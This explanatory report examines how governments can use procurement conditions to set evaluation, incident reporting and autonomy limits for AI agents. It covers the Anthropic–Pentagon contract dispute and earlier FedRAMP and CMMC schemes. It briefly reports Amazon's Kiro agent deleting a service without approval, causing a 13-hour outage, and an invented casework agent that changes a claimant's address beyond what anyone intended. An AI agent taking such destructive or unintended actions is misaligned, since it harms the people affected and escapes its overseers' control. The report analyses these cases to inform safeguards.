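# Government procurement conditions for AI agents: evaluation, incident reporting and limits on autonomy

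## AI agents and how a public contract binds a supplier

Procurement conditions are terms in a government contract that a supplier must meet to win or keep the work. Public buyers use them for ordinary matters such as delivery dates and data security, and can also use them for safety. A government that buys an AI agent can require tests before the agent goes live, prompt reports when it does something wrong, and limits on what it may do without a person's approval.

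An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools, such as sending messages, running code or changing records, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. The trade press article *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (Breaking Defense, 2026) makes the same distinction, describing an agent as a system that takes an instruction and acts on it, for example by replying to emails or updating software.

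### What a buyer gets with an agent

To do its work, an agent needs credentials, such as an account, a password or a digital key, that let it open and change files. Its mistakes may alter a record or send a letter before anybody checks, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if somebody relies on it. Agents also sometimes run for hours, so an early mistake can affect dozens of later steps. Breaking Defense describes how Kiro, an Amazon Web Services agent, reportedly chose to upgrade a software service by deleting it and starting again. Kiro did not need anyone's approval to do this, and the outage lasted 13 hours.

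The AI model is only one part of such a product. Another is the scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. Two agents with the same model can behave quite differently if one scaffold lets the model delete files and the other only lets it read them. A buyer therefore learns little about the agent from a test report on the model alone. The buyer's own staff may also change the set-up. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* announced a tool that all three million of the department's personnel can use to build agents without writing code and share them with their teams for immediate use.

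An agent's autonomy is how much it may do without a person approving or watching. A buyer can set it separately for each kind of action, for example with stricter limits on payments than on filing. Strict limits take staff time, which many agencies lack. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports this view from an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture.

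Nobody seems to publish a good count of the agents that governments run. The largest official figure comes from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which in June 2026 reported "hundreds of thousands of AI agents" in the first six months of GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform (CDAO, 2026). Many of these probably do very little. In mid-April, less than five weeks after the tool for building agents appeared, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that there had been 103,000 agents and 1.1 million sessions, or about eleven sessions per agent, and that some of the most popular agents drafted routine staff papers for a human to review. Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* that by September the department was looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents.

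Federal civilian agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in their annual inventory for 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). That total covers all types of AI and excludes the Pentagon. The inventory form, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets out in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), has no field for the records a system can change or the steps it can take without approval. An agency may report AI that books travel as one collective entry for the whole organisation.

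### An invented example: the casework agent

The following case and its numbers are invented. A benefits agency buys an agent that reads claimants' letters, updates case records, sends replies and can propose stopping a payment. It handles 20,000 cases a month and takes about six actions per case, or about 120,000 actions a month. If one action in a thousand goes wrong, the agency has about 120 errors to find each month. Some will be trivial, such as a letter in the wrong folder, but others will be serious, such as a reply that gives a claimant the wrong deadline for an appeal.

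The agency signs its contract with an integrator, a firm that assembles systems from other firms' parts. The integrator built the scaffold and pays a separate company, the developer, for access to the model.

According to Brookings, 17 of the AI uses in the US Social Security Administration's 2025 inventory, just over half, support service delivery and benefits processing. The inventory does not show how many of these are agents.

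### Why a software licence misses the agent

A software licence mainly sets out how many people may use a product, for how long and at what price. The supplier usually warrants that the product will work as documented, and repairs it or refunds the money if it does not. These terms suit software that behaves the same way every time and acts only when a user operates it.

If the benefits agency bought its agent on such a licence, the document would state how many caseworkers may log in, but probably not whether the agent may send a reply that no caseworker has read. In its advice on contracts for agents, the law firm Bristows treats permissions as central, because a system that may read data carries a different risk from one that may send messages or execute transactions. It also doubts that the usual warranty works, since an agent can respond differently to the same input on different days.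 It suggests defining expected behaviour instead, by stating which actions fall within the system's purpose and which fall outside it.

The hardest case on the firm's list is an agent that stays within its technical permissions but does something the customer never intended. For example, a claimant writes that she is staying with her sister for a fortnight. The casework agent, which has permission to edit addresses, changes her address of record, and her next payment notice goes to the wrong house. Because there was no security breach and the software worked as documented, the agency would have little to claim under a plain licence.

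Bristows adds a right to switch the agent off quickly, with a stated time for the shutdown to take effect, and a duty on the supplier to keep usable logs. Usable logs are hard to keep because the integrator and the developer may each hold part of the record of a single case. The firm also wants the customer to be able to take its configurations and operating history when the contract ends, in a form it can use elsewhere.

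*Procuring Trust* (Markham, 2026), written for British public bodies, starts from a simpler complaint, that buyers cannot tell from the label "AI-powered" what they are buying. The contract has to specify the use and the part AI plays in it. Both texts are lawyers' advice. They explain well where standard terms fall short, but they offer no evidence yet on how the replacement clauses perform in a dispute.

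### The stages of a public purchase

A public purchase opens with a solicitation, a document describing what the buyer wants and the terms on which it will buy. The buyer has to do much of its thinking before then. In the United States the rulebook is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Its rewritten chapter on commercial products, *Part 12* (2025), places quality requirements and computer software under "presolicitation", before the buyer sees any offers. A condition forgotten at this stage is hard to add later, because bidders will have set their prices without it and a losing bidder may object that it would have made a different offer had the condition been included.

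At the award stage, the buyer compares the offers against its published criteria and picks a winner. The benefits agency, for instance, could score each bidder on how its agent handles a set of old cases.

The signed contract contains the clauses, the terms that create duties on each side. Under the standard federal terms for commercial purchases, the buyer can then change the contract only with the supplier's written agreement, and the supplier can ask for money in return.

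After delivery, the buyer checks what it has received, often with an acceptance test that the system must pass before the buyer accepts it and pays. Markham recommends a test that reflects real operational use, which for the casework agent would mean realistic letters, with bad handwriting and missing reference numbers. Buyers of older software could mostly expect an accepted version to stay the same, but an agent can change the week after acceptance if the developer replaces its underlying model. Markham therefore also wants the parties to agree in advance how the supplier releases updates and who checks them.

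During contract performance, the agent works and the buyer pays. This is the longest stage, and the one in which reporting duties, log inspections and suspensions apply.

When a contract comes up for renewal, the buyer can leave or ask for better conditions. Federal AI deals reached this point in the autumn of 2026. *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026) describes how a government-wide agreement with OpenAI moved from $1 a year to charges based on consumption from 1 October, while the deals for Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini were due to expire at the end of September. The chief information officer of the Office of Personnel Management, the federal human resources agency, told a conference that the agency wanted to keep several tools so that vendors would have to compete. Keeping several tools is easier with chatbots than with an agent that has two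 years of case history in its memory, which is one reason exit terms matter. Pricing by use also matters more for agents, because they may call the model many times to finish one task.

### Who owes the duty, and whose terms prevail

The prime contractor, the firm that signs with the government, is often a reseller or an integrator rather than the model's developer. Outside firms are heavily involved in federal AI. Brookings found that contractors were behind 72% of the fully deployed federal AI uses for which agencies had reported an origin, although most entries in the inventory gave no origin.

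A contract binds the parties to it, so in the invented case the integrator has contractual duties to the agency and the developer has none. If the developer discovers a fault in the model, the integrator can pass on only what the developer chooses to tell it. The usual remedy is flowdown, a clause requiring the prime contractor to impose a duty from the main contract on its subcontractors. Here, the integrator would have to write the same reporting duty into its own agreement with the developer. Even then, the developer normally owes that duty to the integrator, so the agency has to enforce it through the integrator.

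Sellers complain about the growing number of such duties. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2025), an association of companies that sell to the US government, counts 27 clauses that suppliers of commercial goods and services had to pass down to subcontractors in January 2025, up from four in 1995. The association has an interest in a shorter list, but it prints both lists so readers can check the count.

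Suppliers also bring their own standard commercial terms, under names such as terms of service or end-user licence agreement. A draft federal definition, which the Coalition for Government Procurement (2015) reproduced in its comments on an earlier proposal, covers paper documents and text that appears on a screen during installation or registration. These terms can enter a purchase without much scrutiny, and they may contradict what the buyer wrote.

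Contracts contain an order of precedence, a ranking that determines which document takes priority when two conflict. The General Services Administration (2018), which buys on behalf of other US agencies, set its order in a rule on commercial supplier agreements. The schedule of supplies and services comes first. A group of paragraphs comes second, including one called "Unenforceable Clauses", which overrides certain vendor terms, such as automatic renewal without the government's approval. A clause that collects duties from statutes and executive orders comes third. The vendor's licence comes fourth, ahead of attachments and the specification.

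Under this ranking, a rule's place in the contract can determine whether it prevails. Suppose the benefits agency's attached specification requires the supplier to give 30 days' notice before changing the model, but the vendor's licence reserves the right to update the service at any time. The licence would probably prevail because it ranks above the specification, unless a paragraph ranked above the licence overrides that term. If the notice requirement were in the schedule instead, it would prevail over the licence.

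Vendor terms can also restrict the government. *Agentic AI in Government Innovation* (Green and Hahm, 2026) describes the dispute over Anthropic's $200 million agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic had negotiated limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons targeting and for domestic surveillance without meaningful human oversight. Pentagon officials responded that such decisions belong to US law and to the agency, and Anthropic sued in March 2026.

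### A contract condition compared with a law

A contract condition binds only firms that choose to sell to the government, whereas a law on AI agents would bind every firm within its reach. The people an agent affects are usually not parties to the contract. A claimant who misses an appeal deadline because an agent gave her a wrong answer may have rights under benefits law, but she generally cannot enforce the agency's contract with the integrator.

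In exchange, the buyer gains speed, because it can put a new condition into its next solicitation without waiting for a legislature. The General Services Administration has written a clause for language models and agents this way. Changes to the general procurement rules can also take effect before rulemaking is complete. US agencies were already using the rewritten FAR, through formal deviations from the old text, when OMB (2026) announced the first of three sets of proposed rules to make it permanent. A later government can remove conditions just as quickly, and the current overhaul aims to speed up buying and reduce paperwork, which does not favour long lists of new duties.

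A contract can cover cases that a general rule leaves out. Federal policy requires minimum risk management for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that serves as the principal basis for a decision or action with serious effects. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow, called that criterion "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The casework agent only proposes stopping a payment, so its owner could argue that the policy does not apply. The contract can avoid this dispute by requiring tests of every agent that proposes stopping a payment, whoever makes the final decision.

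The agency buying the AI agent has to enforce the contract itself. It must notice a breach and then refuse acceptance, withhold payment or end the contract, which may mean losing a service it depends on. Agencies may lack the capacity to do this. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact AI uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of the information on risk measures that OMB requires. Missing information does not prove that a safeguard is missing, but an agency that cannot complete the required reporting on its own AI will have trouble checking a supplier's logs of 120,000 actions a month.

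## How much a government buyer can demand

Procurement law restricts what a public buyer can demand, and the buyer's leverage also depends on how much the supplier wants the work. A condition is stronger as an entry requirement than as a contract clause, because a bidder that fails an entry requirement does not get the contract, whereas a supplier that breaks a clause two years later usually keeps the work during the dispute.

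### Five places for a condition

The earliest point at which a buyer can make demands is entry qualification, a pass-or-fail check on the firm itself. Security vetting is one example. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went through 18 months of it before it could support classified American projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A qualification is simple to apply and keeps unsuitable firms out, but it checks the firm rather than the agent and tends to favour large, established suppliers. In the hypothetical benefits case, the bidder is the integrator, so a check on the bidder's safety record would miss the developer unless the agency asked about both.

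A technical specification describes the product that every bidder must offer. The benefits agency could specify that the agent itself must be technically unable to stop a payment. Bidders then cannot drop that limit to offer a lower price. The agency has to know what suppliers can deliver, though, because a specification that nobody can meet attracts no bids.

An agency that does not know how much safety to demand can make safety a scored award criterion and let bidders compete on it. However, a low price can then make up for poor safety. Suppose the agency awards up to 60 points for price, 20 for service and 20 for safety. One bidder scores 60, 15 and 5, for a total of 80. A safer rival scores 45, 15 and 18, for a total of 78, and loses. A minimum safety score of 12 would have excluded the first bidder.

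Contract performance clauses govern the work after the contract is awarded. They suit duties the supplier can carry out only once the agent is running, such as reporting incidents, keeping logs or giving notice of a new model. They also depend most on the buyer's willingness to enforce them.

Under prior authorisation, a central body approves a product before any agency may use it. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) does this for cloud services, and in June 2025 it approved Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work. One thorough check can serve many buyers, including small ones that could not run it themselves. But the check covers the product only as it was when tested, so the Department of War had each new Claude model tested again before operational use.

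### What the law lets a buyer ask for

The European Union's main procurement directive, from 2014, requires award criteria and performance conditions to be linked to the subject matter of the contract. They may concern any stage of the product's life, including the production process, but the directive's preamble rules out demands about a company's general policies.

In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice accepted in principle that an Austrian buyer could give 45% of the marks in an electricity tender for renewable electricity (*EVN and Wienstrom*). However, the buyer had counted the renewable electricity that bidders could supply beyond its expected consumption. The court rejected this because it rewarded electricity that the buyer was not buying. It also objected that the buyer had no way to verify the bidders' figures.

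By the same reasoning, a European benefits agency could ask for test results for the model version used in its casework agent, and probably for details of how the developer trained it. The agency probably could not require the developer to test every model it sells. It would also need a way to check bidders' answers to any safety criterion, so awarding points for an unsupported promise of "responsible AI" would be open to challenge.

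American law reaches a similar result through different rules. Federal agencies may include restrictive conditions only to the extent that they need them or a law authorises them. Under a rule that goes back to a 1994 statute, contracts for commercial products should also, as far as practicable, contain only clauses that law or executive order requires or that match customary commercial practice. Under the traditional rule, an officer needs a waiver to depart from customary practice. For commercial software, the starting point is the licence that the vendor offers to the public.

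This makes an unusual safety clause harder to justify than a familiar one. The market for agents is so young that it is not obvious which terms are customary. Bristows advises negotiating shutdown rights and usable logs, and a government buyer who finds that private customers already do so can reasonably argue that these terms are customary. The preference for customary terms also protects some limits that vendors impose. The law-firm note *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* describes usage policies, which list what customers may not do with a vendor's model, as common among AI vendors.

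### What the government's money is worth to a developer

Very little of the more than $700 billion that the US federal government spends on contracts each year goes to the leading AI developers, and they have many other customers. This weakens the argument from size that people who want to use procurement for safety often make, even though few suppliers would willingly give up a customer that large.

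Anthropic's two-year, $200 million agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year. In its February 2026 funding announcement, the company put its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $14 billion. The agreement therefore made up at most about 0.7% of revenue, a small enough share that a company could give it up.

The government could put more pressure on Anthropic through its contractors than through its own agreement with the company. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that a full ban on business with federal agencies and defence contractors would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue. Even $2 billion would be twenty times the maximum annual revenue from the Pentagon agreement. As the plaintiff, Anthropic had a reason to estimate high, but the government offered no evidence against the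 estimate. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons.

A benefits agency has no such leverage. Its main sanction is withholding payment, and the near-free offers of 2025 weakened it. Through OneGov, the General Services Administration's programme for negotiating government-wide software deals, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models for $1 per agency, and Google for 47 cents. Suppose the agency may withhold 5% of a supplier's annual payment for late incident reports. An integrator paid $3 million a year could lose $150,000, which is enough for it to care, but a company paid $1 could lose only five cents.

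A token price also makes every safety condition a pure cost to the vendor, because the payment is too small to fund an extra test. Staff get used to the tool during the cheap year, which weakens the buyer's position when the full price takes effect. But the vendors made these offers to gain a foothold in government, and several wanted one at the same time, so the General Services Administration probably had more bargaining power before it accepted the offers than individual agencies have had since. The later move to usage-based charges at least gives agencies a payment to withhold.

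Joint purchasing raises bargaining power more dependably. If a proper test of the casework agent costs $200,000, it adds about 7% to a $3 million contract, and a bidder may well refuse the test or charge for it. Twenty agencies that buy together can split the test for $10,000 each and offer the bidder $60 million of work a year. They can also share the few people who know how to interpret the results. Groups of American states already buy through shared contracts.

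The drawback of joint buying is that one decision applies to every participant, so the buyer can quickly remove a safe product or a safety condition for all of them. When President Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic in February 2026, the General Services Administration immediately suspended every Anthropic model on USAi, a platform that serves many agencies.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

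The order to drop Anthropic arose from a dispute over contract terms. The fullest account is the summary of undisputed facts by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Department of War had a version for national security work called Claude Gov. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the written policy. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter a model or shut it down once the department had it.

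In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Department of War discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

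Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might expose its systems to sabotage or spying. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous to use and the second that the government needed it. Amodei refused on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

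About an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Department of War and others to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and also declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial activity with Anthropic. Agencies began cutting off access the same day. Anthropic received formal notice of the designation on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the four-page memorandum justifying it, told Amodei in an email about the contract language, "I think we are very close here".

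### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It has won in one and lost in the other.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The older statute, from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic meant to do so. The government first warned that the company might switch Claude off during an operation, but later dropped that argument and relied on the risk that Anthropic would tamper with a future version. It conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She added that the department remained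 free to choose another vendor.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, heard the case under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion two to one.

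That decision depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, and the majority held that this does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) details the reasoning. Anthropic has no remote off-switch, but it shapes the behaviour of each new version through training, and the department cannot use old versions indefinitely. The majority also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

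Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", and she read it to require deliberate subversion. On that reading, it does not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on the use of its product. She also pointed out that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

Her reading seems closer to what people ordinarily mean by a supply-chain risk. The majority's reading has the advantage of taking "any person" literally, and reflects a real worry about buying a product whose maker keeps changing it. But every developer trains its next version, so if training is enough, the law covers the whole industry, and the Secretary can decide which company to exclude after seeing which one refuses his terms.

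The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force, so contractors may not use Anthropic's models on defence contracts, as MeriTalk explained in April. Lin's ruling blocks the ban across the rest of government and Hegseth's order against all commercial dealings, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take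 the case because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who should set the limits

The government argues that an elected government should decide how its armed forces fight, within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Michael also raised a practical objection in a declaration to the San Francisco court. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. If that is accurate, it was a poor proposal, since a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. The appeals court's majority similarly feared that an "overly constrained" model might shut down and cause an operation to fail.

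Anthropic accepted that military decisions belong to the department, but argued that a maker knows best where its product fails, and that Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human control. On surveillance, it argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit because AI can do things with data on Americans that lawmakers never anticipated when they wrote existing law. The company could also point out that the same restrictions had applied while the department gave it high security clearances and praised its work.

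Whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons is largely a factual question. The department already evaluated each new version itself, so the contract could have made permission depend on the result of a test both sides had agreed on beforehand. The limit on surveillance is harder to settle because how much surveillance a country should allow is a political question. A developer has no special authority on that question, although it may still decline to sell for that purpose. The government's position is a strong reason to buy elsewhere but a much weaker reason to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

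The government did buy elsewhere. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put eight companies' technology on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection and Oracle. The department's statement, quoted by DW, described the purpose as "lawful operational use". Google's agreement reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose" (Hiru News, *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*, citing Reuters). The General Services Administration used nearly the same words in the first draft of its own AI clause. Some of these agreements may contain safeguards. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed a "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract.

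Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of the two prohibited uses but did not necessarily prevent the uses themselves, because a vendor can't set limits for other vendors. The buyer's demand is more troubling for people who hope to make AI agents safer through procurement. One of the two limits was a limit on autonomy that a cautious buyer might have written into the contract itself, but the largest buyer in the country used its power to take it out.

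### The argument over regulating AI by contract

Scholars were debating this use of contracts well before the Pentagon dispute. Ben Dor and Coglianese were hopeful about it in *Procurement as AI Governance* (2021). They argued that legislatures had passed few rules for AI, but agencies were buying it anyway, and a contract could require vendors to disclose how a system worked and submit to audits. For the claimant whose payment depends on the casework agent, such a clause is much better than waiting for a statute.

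Mulligan and Bamberger warned in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that when an agency buys a system that sorts people or ranks cases, it is also buying policy choices, such as which kind of error to tolerate. If officials treat this as an ordinary purchase, the vendor makes those choices without the public reasons and consultation that a new regulation would need. They proposed making those procedures part of the purchase. This would help with the casework agent, because claimants' groups could comment on how it should treat a doubtful letter. It would also slow the purchase, and speed is one of the main attractions of acting by contract.

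Sanchez-Graells (2024) went further in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, whose subtitle calls the idea a "regulatory hallucination". He argues that public buyers are poorly placed to guard against AI's harms because they generally lack the skills to regulate it and want the promised savings. They are also likely to borrow standards from the industry they are supposed to control. He would give the job to an independent authority. But that authority would have to exist first, and someone would still have to turn its rules into duties for a particular supplier. A regulator could require tests of every benefits agent, but the contract would still have to set out who pays for them and what happens when the agent fails.

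The Pentagon dispute mostly supports the critics. One memorandum from the Secretary changed the terms for every AI contract in the department, and the negotiations took place largely in private emails. Much of the detail became public only because Anthropic sued. One point against the critics is that a contract allowing "all lawful uses" is still limited by law. If Congress prohibited a particular kind of autonomous weapon or surveillance, the prohibition would apply to the department's use of every supplier's model, including those of companies that never asked for a limit.

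## What earlier conditions on cloud and software suppliers achieved

For more than a decade, American agencies have set security conditions for cloud and software suppliers and relied on three kinds of proof that suppliers meet them. With self-attestation, the supplier signs a statement that it meets the requirement. With third-party assessment, an independent body inspects the supplier. Prior authorisation, which FedRAMP uses, usually adds a government decision to an independent assessment. In 2026 the government withdrew, suspended or redesigned its main scheme of each kind.

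### FedRAMP: approval before use

OMB set up FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies would not all have to inspect the same cloud service separately. *Cloud Security* (2024) is a good guide to how FedRAMP has worked. It comes from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

On the usual route, a cloud provider first finds an agency willing to sponsor it. It then hires an accredited assessor, which tests the service's security controls (safeguards such as encryption or rules on who may log in) and writes a report. The provider draws up a plan for fixing the weaknesses the assessor found. The sponsoring agency reviews the file and, if it can accept the remaining risk, issues an "authority to operate". Finally, the FedRAMP office reviews the assessor's work and lists the service as authorised. Other agencies can reuse the file, though each must still issue its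 own authority to operate.

The provider chooses and pays its assessor, as a company does its auditor, so the assessor has some reason to be lenient. Providers, however, complained to GAO that assessors were inconsistent.

Approved providers also have continuing duties. Under the older FedRAMP rules (Rev5), a provider scanned its systems every month and had 30 days to fix a serious weakness, and an assessor returned every year. The provider had to notify the affected agencies and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the government's civilian cyber defence agency, within one hour of identifying a suspected security incident. It also needed approval before making a significant change to the service, which could delay security improvements. In 2025 FedRAMP began to replace approval of changes with notice. A provider could make routine changes without telling anyone, but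 had to report an ordinary "adaptive" change within ten business days after making it and announce a "transformative" change 30 business days ahead.

Few of the six agencies and 13 providers that GAO questioned kept good accounts of these costs, and most could offer only estimates. Eight providers put their costs at $12.4 million in total, an average of about $1.55 million, with individual figures ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million. The figures vary partly because providers counted different things. One provider reported $367,000 for its assessor alone, while a small business reported $3 million, including staff, contractors and changes to its systems. Most agency estimates for sponsoring a service fell between $69,000 and $400,000.

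The best argument for central authorisation is reuse, which spreads these costs across several agencies. In April 2023 there were 300 authorised services. The 24 major agencies had used their authorisations 1,478 times, up from 926 in July 2019. That is about five uses per service, so if $1.55 million is typical, the provider's cost is roughly $310,000 per use.

The delays are harder to measure. Agencies and providers both told GAO that they had trouble getting timely answers, and providers struggled to find a sponsor. This is especially hard for a new company, because an agency has little reason to sponsor a product it has never used. FedRAMP had reached 300 authorised services in almost eleven years, an average of about 28 a year, and another 92 were in process. Some providers also lost time when Congress replaced the board that ran a second route to approval. The House Oversight Committee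 (2024) complained that firms partway through the board's process faced "indefinite uncertainty and monitoring costs".

Agencies did not always follow the FedRAMP rule. In 2019 GAO reported that 15 of 24 agencies sometimes used cloud services without FedRAMP authorisation, and one of them used 90 such services. Nine agencies still used some in late 2022, including the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP. Some officials had understandable reasons, such as that a service was older than the programme or that no authorised product met their need. But GAO also blamed OMB, which had made FedRAMP compulsory without properly monitoring whether agencies complied.

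It is hard to tell whether FedRAMP has prevented breaches, but it has not prevented all of them. In 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's Exchange Online, which had FedRAMP authorisation. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, investigated and concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. The board recommended that FedRAMP re-examine old authorisations and hold special reviews after serious events. One failure among hundreds of services does not discredit the programme, but it shows that serious weaknesses can remain in an approved service despite monthly scans and yearly assessments.

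The redesign, called FedRAMP 20x, is meant to reduce paperwork and rely more on evidence from running systems. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that certification should rest on the outcomes of a provider's decisions, and that the provider's plans "are not particularly relevant". Even providers that stay on Rev5 for now must replace Word and Excel documents with machine-readable files, which they should fill automatically with real data where possible. A provider that neglects its continuing duties will lose its certification. FedRAMP has also stopped calling its approval an "authorisation", because too many people inside and outside government thought it meant that the whole government had accepted the risk.

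FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) scheduled 20x applications for the three lower classes of certification to open in August 2026. A pilot for the highest class is scheduled to run from October 2026 to March 2027. New Rev5 certifications end on 11 June 2027, and existing ones last until at least the end of 2028. FedRAMP will not start enforcing most of the new rules on Rev5 providers until January 2027, so it is too early to say whether automated evidence catches more than the old documents did.

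### The defence clause and its 72-hour report

The Pentagon put its main security condition into the contract itself, through clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the department's additions to the FAR. The clause applies to contractors that handle "controlled unclassified information", which is government information that is not secret but is protected by law or federal policy, such as technical drawings. These contractors must meet 110 security requirements written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body.

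They must also report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. The definition includes events with only a "potentially adverse effect" on a system or its information. The contractor must then keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days, submit any malicious software it has isolated, and give the department's investigators access if they ask. The same duties apply to subcontractors that handle the information. The department's rules add that a report is not, by itself, evidence that the contractor's security was inadequate. This matters because a firm that expects punishment for every report has a reason not to look hard for incidents.

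The clause has one large gap, which is that it exempts contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products. If a buyer copied that exemption into a clause for agents, a supplier could avoid the duty by selling an off-the-shelf agent.

At first, the department accepted contractors' own statements that they met the 110 requirements. In 2019 its Inspector General examined contractors' networks and found that they did not consistently have the required controls, including basic ones such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). The department's contracting offices had no process for checking whether contractors met the requirements.

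From late 2020, contractors had to score themselves and post the result in a government database. A firm that meets all 110 requirements scores 110. It loses one, three or five points for most of the requirements it misses, so scores can fall as low as minus 203. This gave the department a score for each firm, but the scores were self-reported.

### CMMC and the shortage of assessors

The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check whether firms were doing what they had already promised. It simplified the scheme after complaints about complexity and cost, and issued the final programme rule in 2024. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels. Firms with only basic contract information assess themselves every year against 15 requirements. Firms with controlled information must meet 110 requirements, and if that information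 relates to defence, an accredited outside organisation must assess them every three years. Firms with the most critical information must meet 24 more requirements, and government staff assess them. At the two higher levels, firms must also affirm every year that they still comply.

A bidder must hold the required CMMC level when the department awards the contract. CMMC therefore made what had been a performance clause a condition of award. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) explains that subcontractors with the same kind of information also need an outside assessment.

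The weak point was the supply of assessors. The Pentagon expected 35% of the roughly 200,000 private companies that work for it to need an outside assessment, or about 70,000 companies every three years. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that there were around 100 assessment organisations in May, while experts thought the department needed thousands. Each of the 100 would have had to finish about 230 assessments a year, or nearly one every working day. GAO found that the department had no documented plan for a shortage. Officials pointed out that leaders could grant waivers, but frequent waivers would defeat the purpose of the scheme.

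The department's own staff were not well prepared either. By September 2025, two months before the first phase began, 267 members of its acquisition workforce had completed the introductory online course on CMMC, and 18 had completed the one for senior officials.

On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended the second phase, which would have made outside assessments a general condition of award from 10 November. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) kept the first phase, with its self-assessments, in place. On 3 September the department instructed contracting officers to remove third-party requirements from open solicitations and existing contracts, MeriTalk reported.

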